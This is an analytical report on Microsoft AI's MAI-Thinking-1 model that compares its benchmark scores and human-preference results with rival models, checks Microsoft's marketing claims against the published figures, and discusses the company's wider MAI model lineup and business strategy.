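| AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 | Solve 30 high-school contest problems per year, with whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers |
| HMMT February 2026 | Solve problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which are usually harder |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that a web search doesn't easily settle |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write programs for 1,055 competition problems, without running them first |
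| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix 500 real problems in popular Python projects |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Complete 731 harder software tasks, often across several files and in several programming languages |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete 89 jobs at a command line, such as debugging, data analysis and system administration |

Each score is the percentage of problems the model solves on a single attempt, averaged over several runs (usually four, but 16 for GPQA Diamond). The model can't try a problem several times and submit its best answer.

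The two SWE-Bench tests most closely resemble the model's own training. They use the same kind of GitHub problem as its coding environments, with the same two tools and the same grading by hidden tests.

### The scores

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
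| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | — | — | 89.9 | — | 79.6 | — | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | — | — | 91.3 | — | 80.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | — | — | — | 92.8 | — | — | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | — | 96.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1 | — | — | 82.4 | 83.3 | 73.1 | — | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | — | — | 95.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | — | 95.3 | 82.6 | 86.2 | — | — | 58.4 | 69.0 |

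Microsoft AI measured only the scores in the first row and copied the rest from the rival developers' reports. A dash means the developer published no score.

The rows therefore come from different set-ups, so differences of two or three points between models mean little. A coding score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. Microsoft AI used a very simple harness that adds each result to the conversation and allows up to 1,000 steps, and a rival with a more elaborate one may have gained a few points from it. On Terminal-Bench, however, Microsoft AI ignored the time limits so that server speed wouldn't affect the score, which can only have helped its model.

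Even allowing for that, MAI-Thinking-1 usually ranks near the bottom. Its best result is second of the four models with a score on AIME 2025. (*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* puts it third, presumably by counting a model that isn't in this table.) It is third of four on HMMT and LiveCodeBench, seventh of eight on GPQA Diamond, fifth of six on SWE-Bench Verified, and last on the other three. In the technical report, Microsoft AI says the model "does not lead the field" but performs consistently well across many areas. The first claim is clearly right, and the second is fair for mathematics and competitive programming but overstates the model's performance on Terminal-Bench.

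The AIME 2025 result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less than half a problem. The contest took place in February 2025, and its solutions were online when Microsoft AI collected its training data, so some solutions may have got past the company's filters.

The 2026 contest is a useful check for memorization, because it took place after the cut-off dates for web pages and PDFs. The model scored 2.5 points lower on it than on the 2025 contest, again a difference of less than one problem, so memorized solutions probably don't explain much of the 2025 score. LiveCodeBench doesn't allow the same check, because its problems date from May 2023 to April 2025 and the GitHub data run to June 2025.

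During training, Microsoft AI also tracked the model's progress with AIME 2025, a hard part of LiveCodeBench, and SWE-Bench Verified. A team that watches a test for months while choosing settings usually scores a little higher on it than on a test it has never used. HMMT 2026 and AIME 2026 are therefore better guides to the model's mathematical ability, and Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 both score higher than MAI-Thinking-1 on AIME 2026.

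### "Toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6

In its announcement, Microsoft AI describes the model as "toe-to-toe with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro". The scores are 52.8 and 53.4, a difference of about 4 tasks out of 731. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks, the usual 95 percent margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here comes to 5.1 points. This somewhat overstates the role of chance, since both models faced the same tasks, but a gap of 0.6 points is far too small to matter on any reasonable calculation. The claim is true.

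Microsoft AI states in the Foundry catalog that MAI-Thinking-1 "matches frontier-model performance" on SWE-Bench Pro. This holds for Opus 4.6 but not for the models that led the test in June. Opus 4.6 has the second lowest of the six SWE-Bench Pro scores in the table. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.1 all score higher than both Opus 4.6 and MAI-Thinking-1, and the leads of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 over MAI-Thinking-1 (5.8 and 5.6 points) are larger than the margin of error.

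MAI-Thinking-1 trails Opus 4.6 on other tests, by 2.8 points on AIME 2025, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19.4 on Terminal-Bench. However, the product page says the model matches leading models on "key software engineering benchmarks", which implies more than one.

MAI-Thinking-1 keeps up with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro but falls behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which is odd because Pro is the harder test. Its training may suit Pro better, since its coding environments came from a very wide range of repositories, while Verified draws on popular Python projects that model developers have had years to optimize for. Anthropic may have run Pro in a less favorable harness. Or some of Pro's answers may have leaked into MAI-Thinking-1's training data, since Microsoft AI reports screening out pull requests only for Verified. Running both models in the same harness would test the harness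 explanation, and testing them on new tasks would check for leaked answers.

### Why the Terminal-Bench score is so low

On Terminal-Bench, MAI-Thinking-1 completed about 41 of the 89 jobs and Opus 4.6 about 58. This gap exceeds the margin of error, which is about 14 points because the test is small. Microsoft AI explains that the model's software engineering training used only the command line and the text editor and included no environments aimed at terminal work. The score therefore measures how well the broader training carries over to jobs the model never practiced.

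The explanation is plausible, but it concerns the type of work rather than the tools. In this test the model had only the command line, which it had used throughout its training. It had learned to find bugs, edit files and rerun tests, but had little practice at configuring servers or repairing damaged databases, and the skill seems to carry over only in part.

For a customer, this is a limit to plan around. Someone who wants an agent to fix well-described bugs in a project with good tests can take some confidence from the SWE-Bench scores. Someone who wants it to manage cloud servers should look at the 46.0, and would have found a better model in June at almost any of the companies in the table. (Rivals may have trained on terminal tasks much like those in the test, in which case their scores overstate their general ability. But the customer with servers to manage still benefits from that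 training.)

### "State of the art for its weight class"

Microsoft's claims about how the model ranks in its weight class grew stronger between June and November, though the published scores stayed the same. In the June model card, Microsoft AI called the model "competitive" with the leading models in its class, and in that month's announcement it described the model as "among the strongest". In the August version of the announcement, it claimed "SOTA performance on maths, knowledge and coding for its weight class" (SOTA means state of the art). By November, the heading on its product page was "Strongest in its weight class".

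Those scores contradict the stronger versions. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, beats MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven tests in the table for which both have a score:

| Test | Kimi K2.6's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 6.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.7 |

Differences in set-up could account for the two smallest leads, but hardly for all seven.

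Microsoft AI doesn't give the size of Kimi K2.6, but the earlier Kimi K2 base model has about as many total parameters as MAI-Thinking-1 and slightly fewer active ones. If Moonshot kept that size for K2.6, as the name suggests, K2.6 is in the same class as MAI-Thinking-1 by either measure, and slightly lighter.

MAI-Thinking-1 does better against DeepSeek V3.2, which has slightly more active parameters but fewer in total. It leads by 3.9 points on AIME 2025, 4.4 on LiveCodeBench and 1.8 on GPQA Diamond, and the two are level on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek V4 is well ahead of it, though the Pro version is also considerably larger. The June results therefore support calling MAI-Thinking-1 "among the strongest models in its weight class", but not "state of the art" unless Microsoft AI means a narrower class that it hasn't defined.

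There is even less evidence about MAI-Thinking-1's knowledge. Apart from GPQA Diamond, where Kimi K2.6 scores 6.3 points higher, Microsoft AI compares the model's general knowledge only with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can say which size class Sonnet 4.6 is in.

### Knowledge, instructions, long documents and tools

Microsoft AI ran both models itself in these areas, as it did for safety and health. This makes the comparison more even than the one in the main table, although Microsoft AI still chose the tests.

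| Test | What it measures | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, with ten options per question | 85 | 87 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short answers about obscure facts | 31 | 29 |
| IFBench | Obeying precise rules that a program can check | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | Following complex instructions over several turns | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping track of instructions and facts in a conversation | 53 | 57 |
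| GraphWalks | Tracing connections through a very long list | 90 | 96 |
| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions about long documents | 61 | 66 |
| CorpusQA | Open questions that draw on many documents | 82 | 79 |
| BFCL v3 | Choosing functions and supplying their inputs | 72 | 76 |

Sonnet 4.6 is ahead on six of the nine tests, mostly by a few points. "Comparable", Microsoft AI's word for it, is about right.

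The exception is IFBench, where MAI-Thinking-1 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 19 points. IFBench checks 58 kinds of rules, such as how many times a word must appear. Microsoft AI trained the model to follow instructions using a catalog of rule-checking programs, some of which came from the researchers who created IFBench. Microsoft AI doesn't say whether the catalog included any of the test's own rules, but the model was trained on rules of this style. It has no lead on the two other tests of following instructions. Most likely, the model is very good at rules a program can check and about as good as Sonnet 4.6 at the vaguer instructions that people normally give.

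GraphWalks tests how a model handles long inputs by giving it a long list of links between points and asking, for example, which points lead directly to a given one. MAI-Thinking-1 does this well at up to 128,000 tokens, half of its 256,000-token window. On LongBench v2, where guessing among four options would score 25, it scores 61 on the 408 questions whose documents fit into the window. CorpusQA has the opposite result, with MAI-Thinking-1 three points ahead of the other model, so neither is clearly better with long documents.

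Microsoft AI left out a fourth test of long text, MRCR, from its main results and explains why in an appendix. MRCR tests counting and copying, for instance by asking a model to repeat the third of several similar passages from far back in a conversation. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60 percent at 256,000 tokens, while the best score from any model was 95 percent. The team then trained a much smaller model on 1,000 artificial examples of the task, which scored above 90 percent.

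Microsoft AI concludes that developers can easily inflate their MRCR scores, and that doing so may not make a model better at anything else. The experiment supports the first point well. The score of 60 still matters, because a lawyer who asks for the exact wording of the third indemnity clause in a 500-page file relies on this skill, and the model is poor at it without special training. Microsoft AI deserves some credit for publishing the score.

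### What the human raters preferred

Benchmarks mostly measure whether an answer is right. To find out which answers people like, Microsoft AI had raters compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,276 tasks. The raters, hired through the data-labeling company Surge AI, didn't know which model had written which answer.

All the tasks were in English, and 30 percent involved several turns of conversation. Experts wrote some, and the rest came from consumer Copilot logs. Open questions, writing, and brainstorming and advice each made up 13 to 14 percent. Summaries, academic help and structured problem-solving were among the categories with 6 to 7 percent each, and a few tasks were role-play or small talk. Microsoft AI excluded Copilot prompts that needed a coding environment, images or outside tools, so the study provides almost no evidence about coding and tool use,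 the uses for which Microsoft mainly sells the model.

For each task, a rater first checked both answers in five areas, using a search engine to verify facts, and marked each area as having no, minor or major issues. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale, from −1.5 ("much worse") to +1.5 ("much better"). Positive numbers in the table favor MAI-Thinking-1, and each area's score has a margin of ± 0.02.

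| | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won, tied, lost | 49%, 6%, 45% | 43%, 5%, 52% |
| Overall preference | +0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Conciseness and relevance | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Style and tone | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Completeness | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Following instructions | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Factuality | −0.02 | −0.03 |

Microsoft's announcement reports only the first of the two comparisons, that users preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6. A lead of 49 to 45 percent is about 50 tasks. If each task produced one comparison, the 95 percent margin on the lead is

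margin = 1.96 × √((0.49 + 0.45 − 0.04²) / 1,276) = 0.053

or about 5 points. The true lead could therefore be anywhere from about 9 points to slightly below zero. By wins and losses alone, the study doesn't establish that people prefer MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6.

The graded score, which also counts how strong each preference was, is slightly stronger evidence that raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1. Its range, 0.01 to 0.13, is just above zero. Microsoft AI doesn't say what kind of margin the ± 0.06 is, but a 95 percent margin fits well. A standard error would make the interval about twice as wide, but one that large is impossible with 1,276 comparisons, because the ratings would have to be more spread out than the scale allows. The graded score is higher than the win count would suggest, so the wins must have been somewhat more emphatic than the losses.

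The effect is tiny whichever measure is used. One step on the scale is 0.5, so the ratings would average 0.07 if raters called six out of seven comparisons a tie and preferred MAI-Thinking-1 by one step in the seventh. The loss to Opus 4.6 is better supported, since 9 points is well outside the margin of error.

MAI-Thinking-1 gained its lead over Sonnet 4.6 through brevity and style. This fits its training, which took both length and style into account. The two models are equal within the margin of error on factuality, completeness and following instructions, so the result does not show that MAI-Thinking-1 is more accurate. Its shorter answers do help people who read dozens of them a day.

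MAI-Thinking-1 was also more concise and better written than Opus 4.6, and its leads in those two areas add up to more than its deficits in the other three. The raters still preferred Opus 4.6 overall. Either they cared more about accuracy and following instructions than about brevity, or Opus 4.6 had strengths, such as depth, that the five areas don't cover.

The study may also have favored MAI-Thinking-1 a little, because prompts for both its training and the test came from Copilot logs. The Claude models' level of reasoning effort could have affected the result in either direction, but Microsoft AI doesn't specify it.

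### Whether the scores describe the model on Foundry

Customers may not be able to reproduce all of these results, because Foundry's limit of 64,000 output tokens is a quarter of what Microsoft AI allowed in the mathematics, science and competitive programming tests. The technical report also has scores at 128,000:

| Test | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
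| AIME 2026 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.3 | 87.7 |

Halving the token limit to 128,000 lowered the model's scores on these tests by up to 2 points. At that limit, its AIME 2025 score is just below the 95.6 that Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.6. The table has no column for 64,000 tokens, and those scores can't be extrapolated from the two higher limits, because the loss depends on how many successful attempts are between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens long. The GPQA Diamond score would probably hold, since the model gained nothing there from doubling the limit to 256,000, but scores on the contest problems are more likely to drop.

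The coding-agent tests, however, fit within Foundry's limits. The model could write at most 8,000 tokens per turn in the two SWE-Bench tests and 32,000 in Terminal-Bench, within a total of 256,000 for the whole task. If the model on Foundry is otherwise the same, a customer should be able to get close to 52.8 on SWE-Bench Pro with the same two tools and simple loop. The published sampling settings for most of the tests are temperature 1 and top-p 0.97, so the model samples tokens in proportion to its own probabilities but ignores the least likely ones, which together make up at most 3 percent of the probability.

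The sold version may differ in other ways, because Microsoft apparently trained the model further over the summer, with shorter reasoning and more tool use. These changes could help customers. If the sold version needs half as many tokens for a contest problem, the 64,000-token limit will rarely matter. Better tool use might also have raised the Terminal-Bench score. But Microsoft AI gives no scores in the catalog, and its August announcement repeats the June figures for AIME.

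Microsoft has published one other set of numbers, on an undated page in Azure's showcase of AI projects. Microsoft AI reports there an AIME 2025 score of 95.9, a context window of 200,000 tokens, and that users rated the model "at parity" with Sonnet 4.6. These claims may describe an earlier version of the model. "Parity" is arguably the better summary of the human study.

On the same page, Microsoft AI says the model earned a gold medal at the 2025 International Math Olympiad, a contest of six problems that require full proofs. The page doesn't explain how the model attempted the problems or who graded the proofs, and the technical report has no Olympiad result. A gold medal would be impressive because Microsoft AI rewrote most proof problems as short-answer questions before training on them, so the claim needs more evidence than the page gives.

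Testing the version sold on Foundry with four attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems would cost about $61 for output at Foundry's prices, even if all 120 attempts used the full 64,000 tokens.

### Independent tests

After the June announcement, Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) noted that the comparisons with Claude still needed neutral replication, and apparently they still do. Only approved customers could use the model until August, which explains the lack of outside tests over the summer but not in the autumn.

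Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, would be the natural place to check the human study. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records dozens of new language models between June and late October, and two of Microsoft's image models, but not MAI-Thinking-1. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on new models, doesn't appear to have published results for it either. These absences aren't evidence of the model's quality, but developers who want their models compared usually get them listed, as Microsoft did with its image models.

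### Against the leading models of late 2026

The competing models in Microsoft's tables were no longer the newest in June. According to Arena's changelog, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had joined its leaderboards in April, more than a month before Microsoft AI announced MAI-Thinking-1, which matched Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had also joined by the time the public preview opened in August. In November, Microsoft AI compared its newest coding and security models with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it has published no such comparison for MAI-Thinking-1.

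The human study allows a rough estimate for ordinary chat, because Claude Opus 4.6 is still on Arena's list and still does well. In the ranking of 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes, Arena (2026) has it in seventh place with a rating of 1,503. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527. Ratings on this scale translate into win rates through

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(share of wins / share of losses)

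so the leader's 24 points mean that people would choose it over Opus 4.6 only about 53 percent of the time.

With ties split evenly, MAI-Thinking-1 won 45.5 percent of its comparisons with Opus 4.6. That would place it 31 points below Opus 4.6 on Arena's scale, at about 1,470, plus or minus 20 points of sampling error. Arena lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 1,476, MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1,466 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,458. All three are inexpensive models from Chinese companies, with a median cost of about one cent per task. The estimate assumes that Surge AI's raters and tasks resemble Arena's users and their prompts, which is only partly true. Still, it suggests that MAI-Thinking-1 would be competitive in everyday conversation but not near the top of the rankings.

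The leading models also differ least in everyday conversation. MAI-Thinking-1 was already 29 points behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the gap with OpenAI's models on harder work has very probably grown.

Opus 4.6 came within a fraction of a problem of a perfect score on AIME 2025, so the test can no longer separate the best models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how Artificial Analysis replaced saturated knowledge tests in its overall index with harder business tasks. Artificial Analysis says the current version combines nine evaluations, including AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. Microsoft AI recommends MAI-Thinking-1 for business work such as financial modeling and forecasting, but none of the 18 benchmarks it ran in June directly tests such work.

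## The model's place in Microsoft's lineup

MAI-Thinking-1 is the only general reasoning model in a family of about two dozen models, most of which handle speech, images or code. Microsoft started the family in August 2025 with MAI-Voice-1, which generates speech, and MAI-1-preview, a general text model. It trained MAI-1-preview on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Suleyman told Semafor that MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight". He described MAI-Thinking-1 in nearly the same words at Build nine months later.

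In April 2026 Microsoft added three models to Foundry, for transcription, speech and images. *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) lists MAI-Voice-1 as one of the three, although it dated from the previous August. Microsoft followed with seven models at Build in June, some of which were variants of the same model (Windows Central, *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs*, 2026).

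| Date | Models | Job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MAI-1-preview | General text |
| | MAI-Voice-1 | Speech generation |
| April 2026 | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Speech to text, in 25 languages |
| | MAI-Image-2 | Image generation |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning |
| | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Everyday coding in GitHub Copilot |
| | MAI-Image-2.5 and its Flash version | Image generation and editing |
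| | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Speech to text, in 43 languages |
| | MAI-Voice-2 and its Flash version | Speech generation, including for voice agents |
| July and August 2026 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Software security |
| | MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, MAI-Image-2.6 | Image generation |
| | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Update of the coding model |
| By October 2026 | MAI-Voice-2.1, MAI-Transcribe-2 | Updates of the speech models |
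| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 and its Flash version | Coding |
| | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Software security |
| | MAI Image 2.7 | Image generation |
| | MAI Realtime 1 | Spoken conversation |

Microsoft updated its image model four times between April and November and its coding model twice between June and November. Over the same period it released one reasoning model, with no numbered updates. This is probably partly because a better reasoning model needs another long run of reinforcement learning and, eventually, a better base model, which Microsoft didn't have until the autumn.

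Microsoft says it released seven models at its Ignite conference in November, five of which are in the table. The other two probably handle speech, since *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) describes the new models as covering coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) includes a model called Decision 1.1 among the seven, but that is very likely a mistake. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) treats Decision 1.1 separately from the MAI family and reports that Microsoft built it on Google's Gemma 4, whereas Microsoft advertises the MAI family as its own work from the ground up.

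### A general reasoner and a small coding model

Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash right after MAI-Thinking-1 in the Build keynote. It has about 5 billion active parameters, a seventh as many as MAI-Thinking-1, so it needs roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations per token instead of 69 billion. Microsoft trained it inside the same GitHub Copilot harness that programmers use. It gives short responses to simple requests and reasons more on complex ones, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026).

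On SWE-Bench Pro, the test Microsoft cites most often for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI reports 52.8 percent for that model and 51 percent for MAI-Code-1-Flash. The difference is about 13 tasks out of 731, well within the margin of error. The comparison is rough because Microsoft AI may have used different harnesses for the two models, but it suggests that customers gain little from using the larger MAI-Thinking-1 to fix well-described bugs. The extra parameters would have to be justified by better results on other work, such as mathematics, science, long documents and general questions.

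Microsoft's safety tests also reflect the two models' different roles. Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 on health advice, misconceptions and general refusals as well as code. For MAI-Code-1-Flash, it lists cybersecurity benchmarks, secure-coding assessments and tests with the model's production filters switched on.

While MAI-Thinking-1 spent the summer in private preview, Microsoft offered MAI-Code-1-Flash to about 10 percent of individual GitHub Copilot users in Visual Studio Code, its code editor. It also began to route some requests to the model from users who had left model choice on "Auto". By late July, millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*. Developers accepted its code about 10 percent more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They were also more likely to come back to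 it on several days, by 6 percent compared with GPT-5.4 Mini and 11 percent compared with Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures come from real work, which gives them one advantage over a benchmark, but they are hard to interpret. Microsoft AI doesn't say whether it assigned developers to models at random. If "Auto" sent the easier requests to MAI-Code-1-Flash, that alone would raise its acceptance rate. Microsoft AI also reports that the model used 10 percent fewer tokens at the median and that developers sent it more messages. They may have sent more because they liked working with it, or because they had to ask again. Both rivals are small, inexpensive models, so the comparison doesn't show how MAI-Code-1-Flash performs against the best ones.

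Microsoft then used MAI-Code-1-Flash, its small coding model, as the starting point for a spreadsheet model, although a general reasoner seven times the size was available. It trained the same checkpoint further in a reinforcement learning environment built around Excel, where the model practiced with spreadsheet tools. Microsoft AI says user feedback puts the result on a par with GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks", which are presumably not the hardest. Still, the result suggests that coding skills carry over to office work when a model gets practice in the new setting.

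### Which Microsoft products run MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has not publicly named any of its own products that run MAI-Thinking-1. The most complete list of where its models work comes from Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, which he posted on 29 July, two weeks before the public preview:

| Product | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 10% more code accepted than from two small rivals |
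| Excel | Version of MAI-Code-1-Flash | Comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Up to 84% lower GPU costs than GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Users save 26% more of the edited images |
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default model |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Up to 89% lower GPU costs |
| Dragon Copilot, for medical notes | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Half as many transcription and language errors |
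| MDASH, a security system | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with GPT-5.4 | First place on the CyberGym benchmark |

The list is current as of July, and Microsoft may have put MAI-Thinking-1 into a product since. Copilot Chat, the general assistant, would be the obvious place for it. Microsoft AI said in July that it was training "efficient models" for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint, but did not say which model it was starting from. At Build, it had said there was "plenty more work to do" to get MAI-Thinking-1 into production.

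Some customers use models that Microsoft has tuned for them. Microsoft AI says that a model tuned for McKinsey's tasks beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost, and that it is developing a health model with Mayo Clinic. These projects may be why both organizations' logos appear on the MAI-Thinking-1 product page, but Microsoft AI does not say that either project uses MAI-Thinking-1.

The McKinsey and Excel projects are examples of Frontier Tuning, a Microsoft offering that trains a customer's MAI model on the customer's own workflows. Suleyman describes the resulting model as "trained on your data, within your environment, controlled by you". At Build, Microsoft AI advertised its tuned Excel model as up to ten times more efficient than GPT-5.4. Its footnote explains that this is a projection of output tokens per dollar, based on OpenAI's public prices and on MAI prices scaled to the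 model's size. This price comparison is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how much computing either model needs.

### Why Microsoft builds models that compete with its partners'

Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, with a stake worth about $135 billion, and it sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Foundry. It therefore earns money on Azure even when customers choose those models over its own.

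For years, Microsoft's ambitions in AI depended on OpenAI. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft AI had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort". Microsoft also sought to extend the partnership through 2030 to keep early access to OpenAI's best models and intellectual property. After the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, he called the result a "best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft was "free to pursue our own superintelligence" and the partnership continued. Microsoft could already build its own models, having released MAI-1-preview two months earlier, but the new terms let it aim for the most capable ones.

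Microsoft executives have given several reasons for spending billions on such models, and they cite cost most often. In April, when Microsoft released its first transcription model, Suleyman told VentureBeat that it needed half as many GPUs as competing models. VentureBeat connected the release to pressure from investors, who had just seen Microsoft's shares have their worst quarter since 2008 and wanted evidence that its spending on data centers would pay off. On the July earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood described using a wider range of models as "a margin improvement opportunity". *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that when Microsoft answers a Copilot request with its own model, it keeps the margin it would otherwise pay to a partner.

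The security system MDASH shows how this works without a model that beats the partners' best. Microsoft designed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to handle up to 90 percent of the tasks and leaves the hardest 10 percent to GPT-5.4. Suppose the large model costs $1 per task and the small one 10 cents. Then

large model for everything: 100 × $1 = $100 per 100 tasks

small model for 90 tasks, large for 10: 90 × $0.10 + 10 × $1 = $19

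At these invented prices, Microsoft saves 81 percent, and the large model still accounts for more than half of the remaining cost. The saving depends on sorting the tasks correctly. If the small model fails on a task and nobody notices, the system costs less because it leaves the failure uncorrected.

This arrangement also leaves little for a medium-sized general model like MAI-Thinking-1 to do, because a small specialized model does the routine work and a partner's frontier model does the hard work. That may explain why Microsoft's products run the Flash models instead of the one it called its flagship reasoning model, although Microsoft hasn't said so.

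Microsoft also wants control over its supply of models. Suleyman argues that every business must now assume that any model it depends on could disappear because of a security incident, a business or policy disagreement, or a geopolitical shift. He recommends keeping tools, memory and context outside the model so that a company can switch models. The State of AI reports that Microsoft sends requests in its own products to an MAI model whenever that model matches or beats the alternative, and sends the rest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even if an in-house model handles only part of the traffic, it gives Microsoft more leverage in negotiations because OpenAI knows that Microsoft has an alternative.

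The argument for replaceable models is good, and it applies to Microsoft's models too. A Foundry customer who follows Suleyman's advice can replace MAI-Thinking-1 with GPT-6.2 Sol in an afternoon, though testing may take the rest of the week.

Microsoft also designed its models and its Maia 200 chip together, which gave it 40 percent more performance per watt than Nvidia's GB200. The Stack notes that this approach lets Microsoft reuse chip designs from its partnership with OpenAI. But some of the savings that Microsoft describes in most detail come from making models small. The Excel model runs on Nvidia's H100 and even on the older A100, and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash also runs on the H100. Microsoft already owns many of these chips, and the largest models have outgrown them.

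### What analysts doubt

Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* argues that Microsoft's MAI models can pay for themselves inside the company's products, even if outside developers don't buy them. If so, low demand for MAI-Thinking-1 on Foundry would be weak evidence against the strategy.

Ehsan agrees about the direction of the effect but doubts its size. Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in its 2026 fiscal year, and its AI business was already bringing in more than $37 billion a year. In a business of that size, a single more efficient model changes costs gradually and is unlikely to affect earnings soon.

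The claims about individual models have met sharper criticism. At Ignite, Microsoft AI said that MAI Code 2 reaches 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the price, and 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, Aleinikov (2026), a cloud and security engineer, objects that the 5 percent figure hides too much. He compares it with list prices and points to what he calls a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark.

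Arithmetic supports his suspicion about the price. If MAI Code 2 costs 40 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent as much as Opus 5.5, then Opus 5.5 must cost eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The gap between the list prices of their close relatives is much smaller, with Claude Opus 4.8 costing 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol on Foundry. If Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have similar prices to these, most of the remaining factor of about 3.2 must come from Opus 5.5 using more tokens per task in Microsoft's tests. "Price" would then mean cost per task. That is a sensible measure, but it depends on the tasks, the harness and the effort setting, and a customer who runs Opus 5.5 at lower effort would save less by switching to MAI Code 2.

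A small drop in performance can also mean a larger percentage increase in failures. If Opus 5.5 solved 75 of 100 tasks, a model with 96 percent of its performance would solve 72, and failures would rise from 25 to 28, a 12 percent increase. For routine work, a 95 percent saving justifies the extra failures. They matter much more when a cheaper model has already failed to fix a bug.

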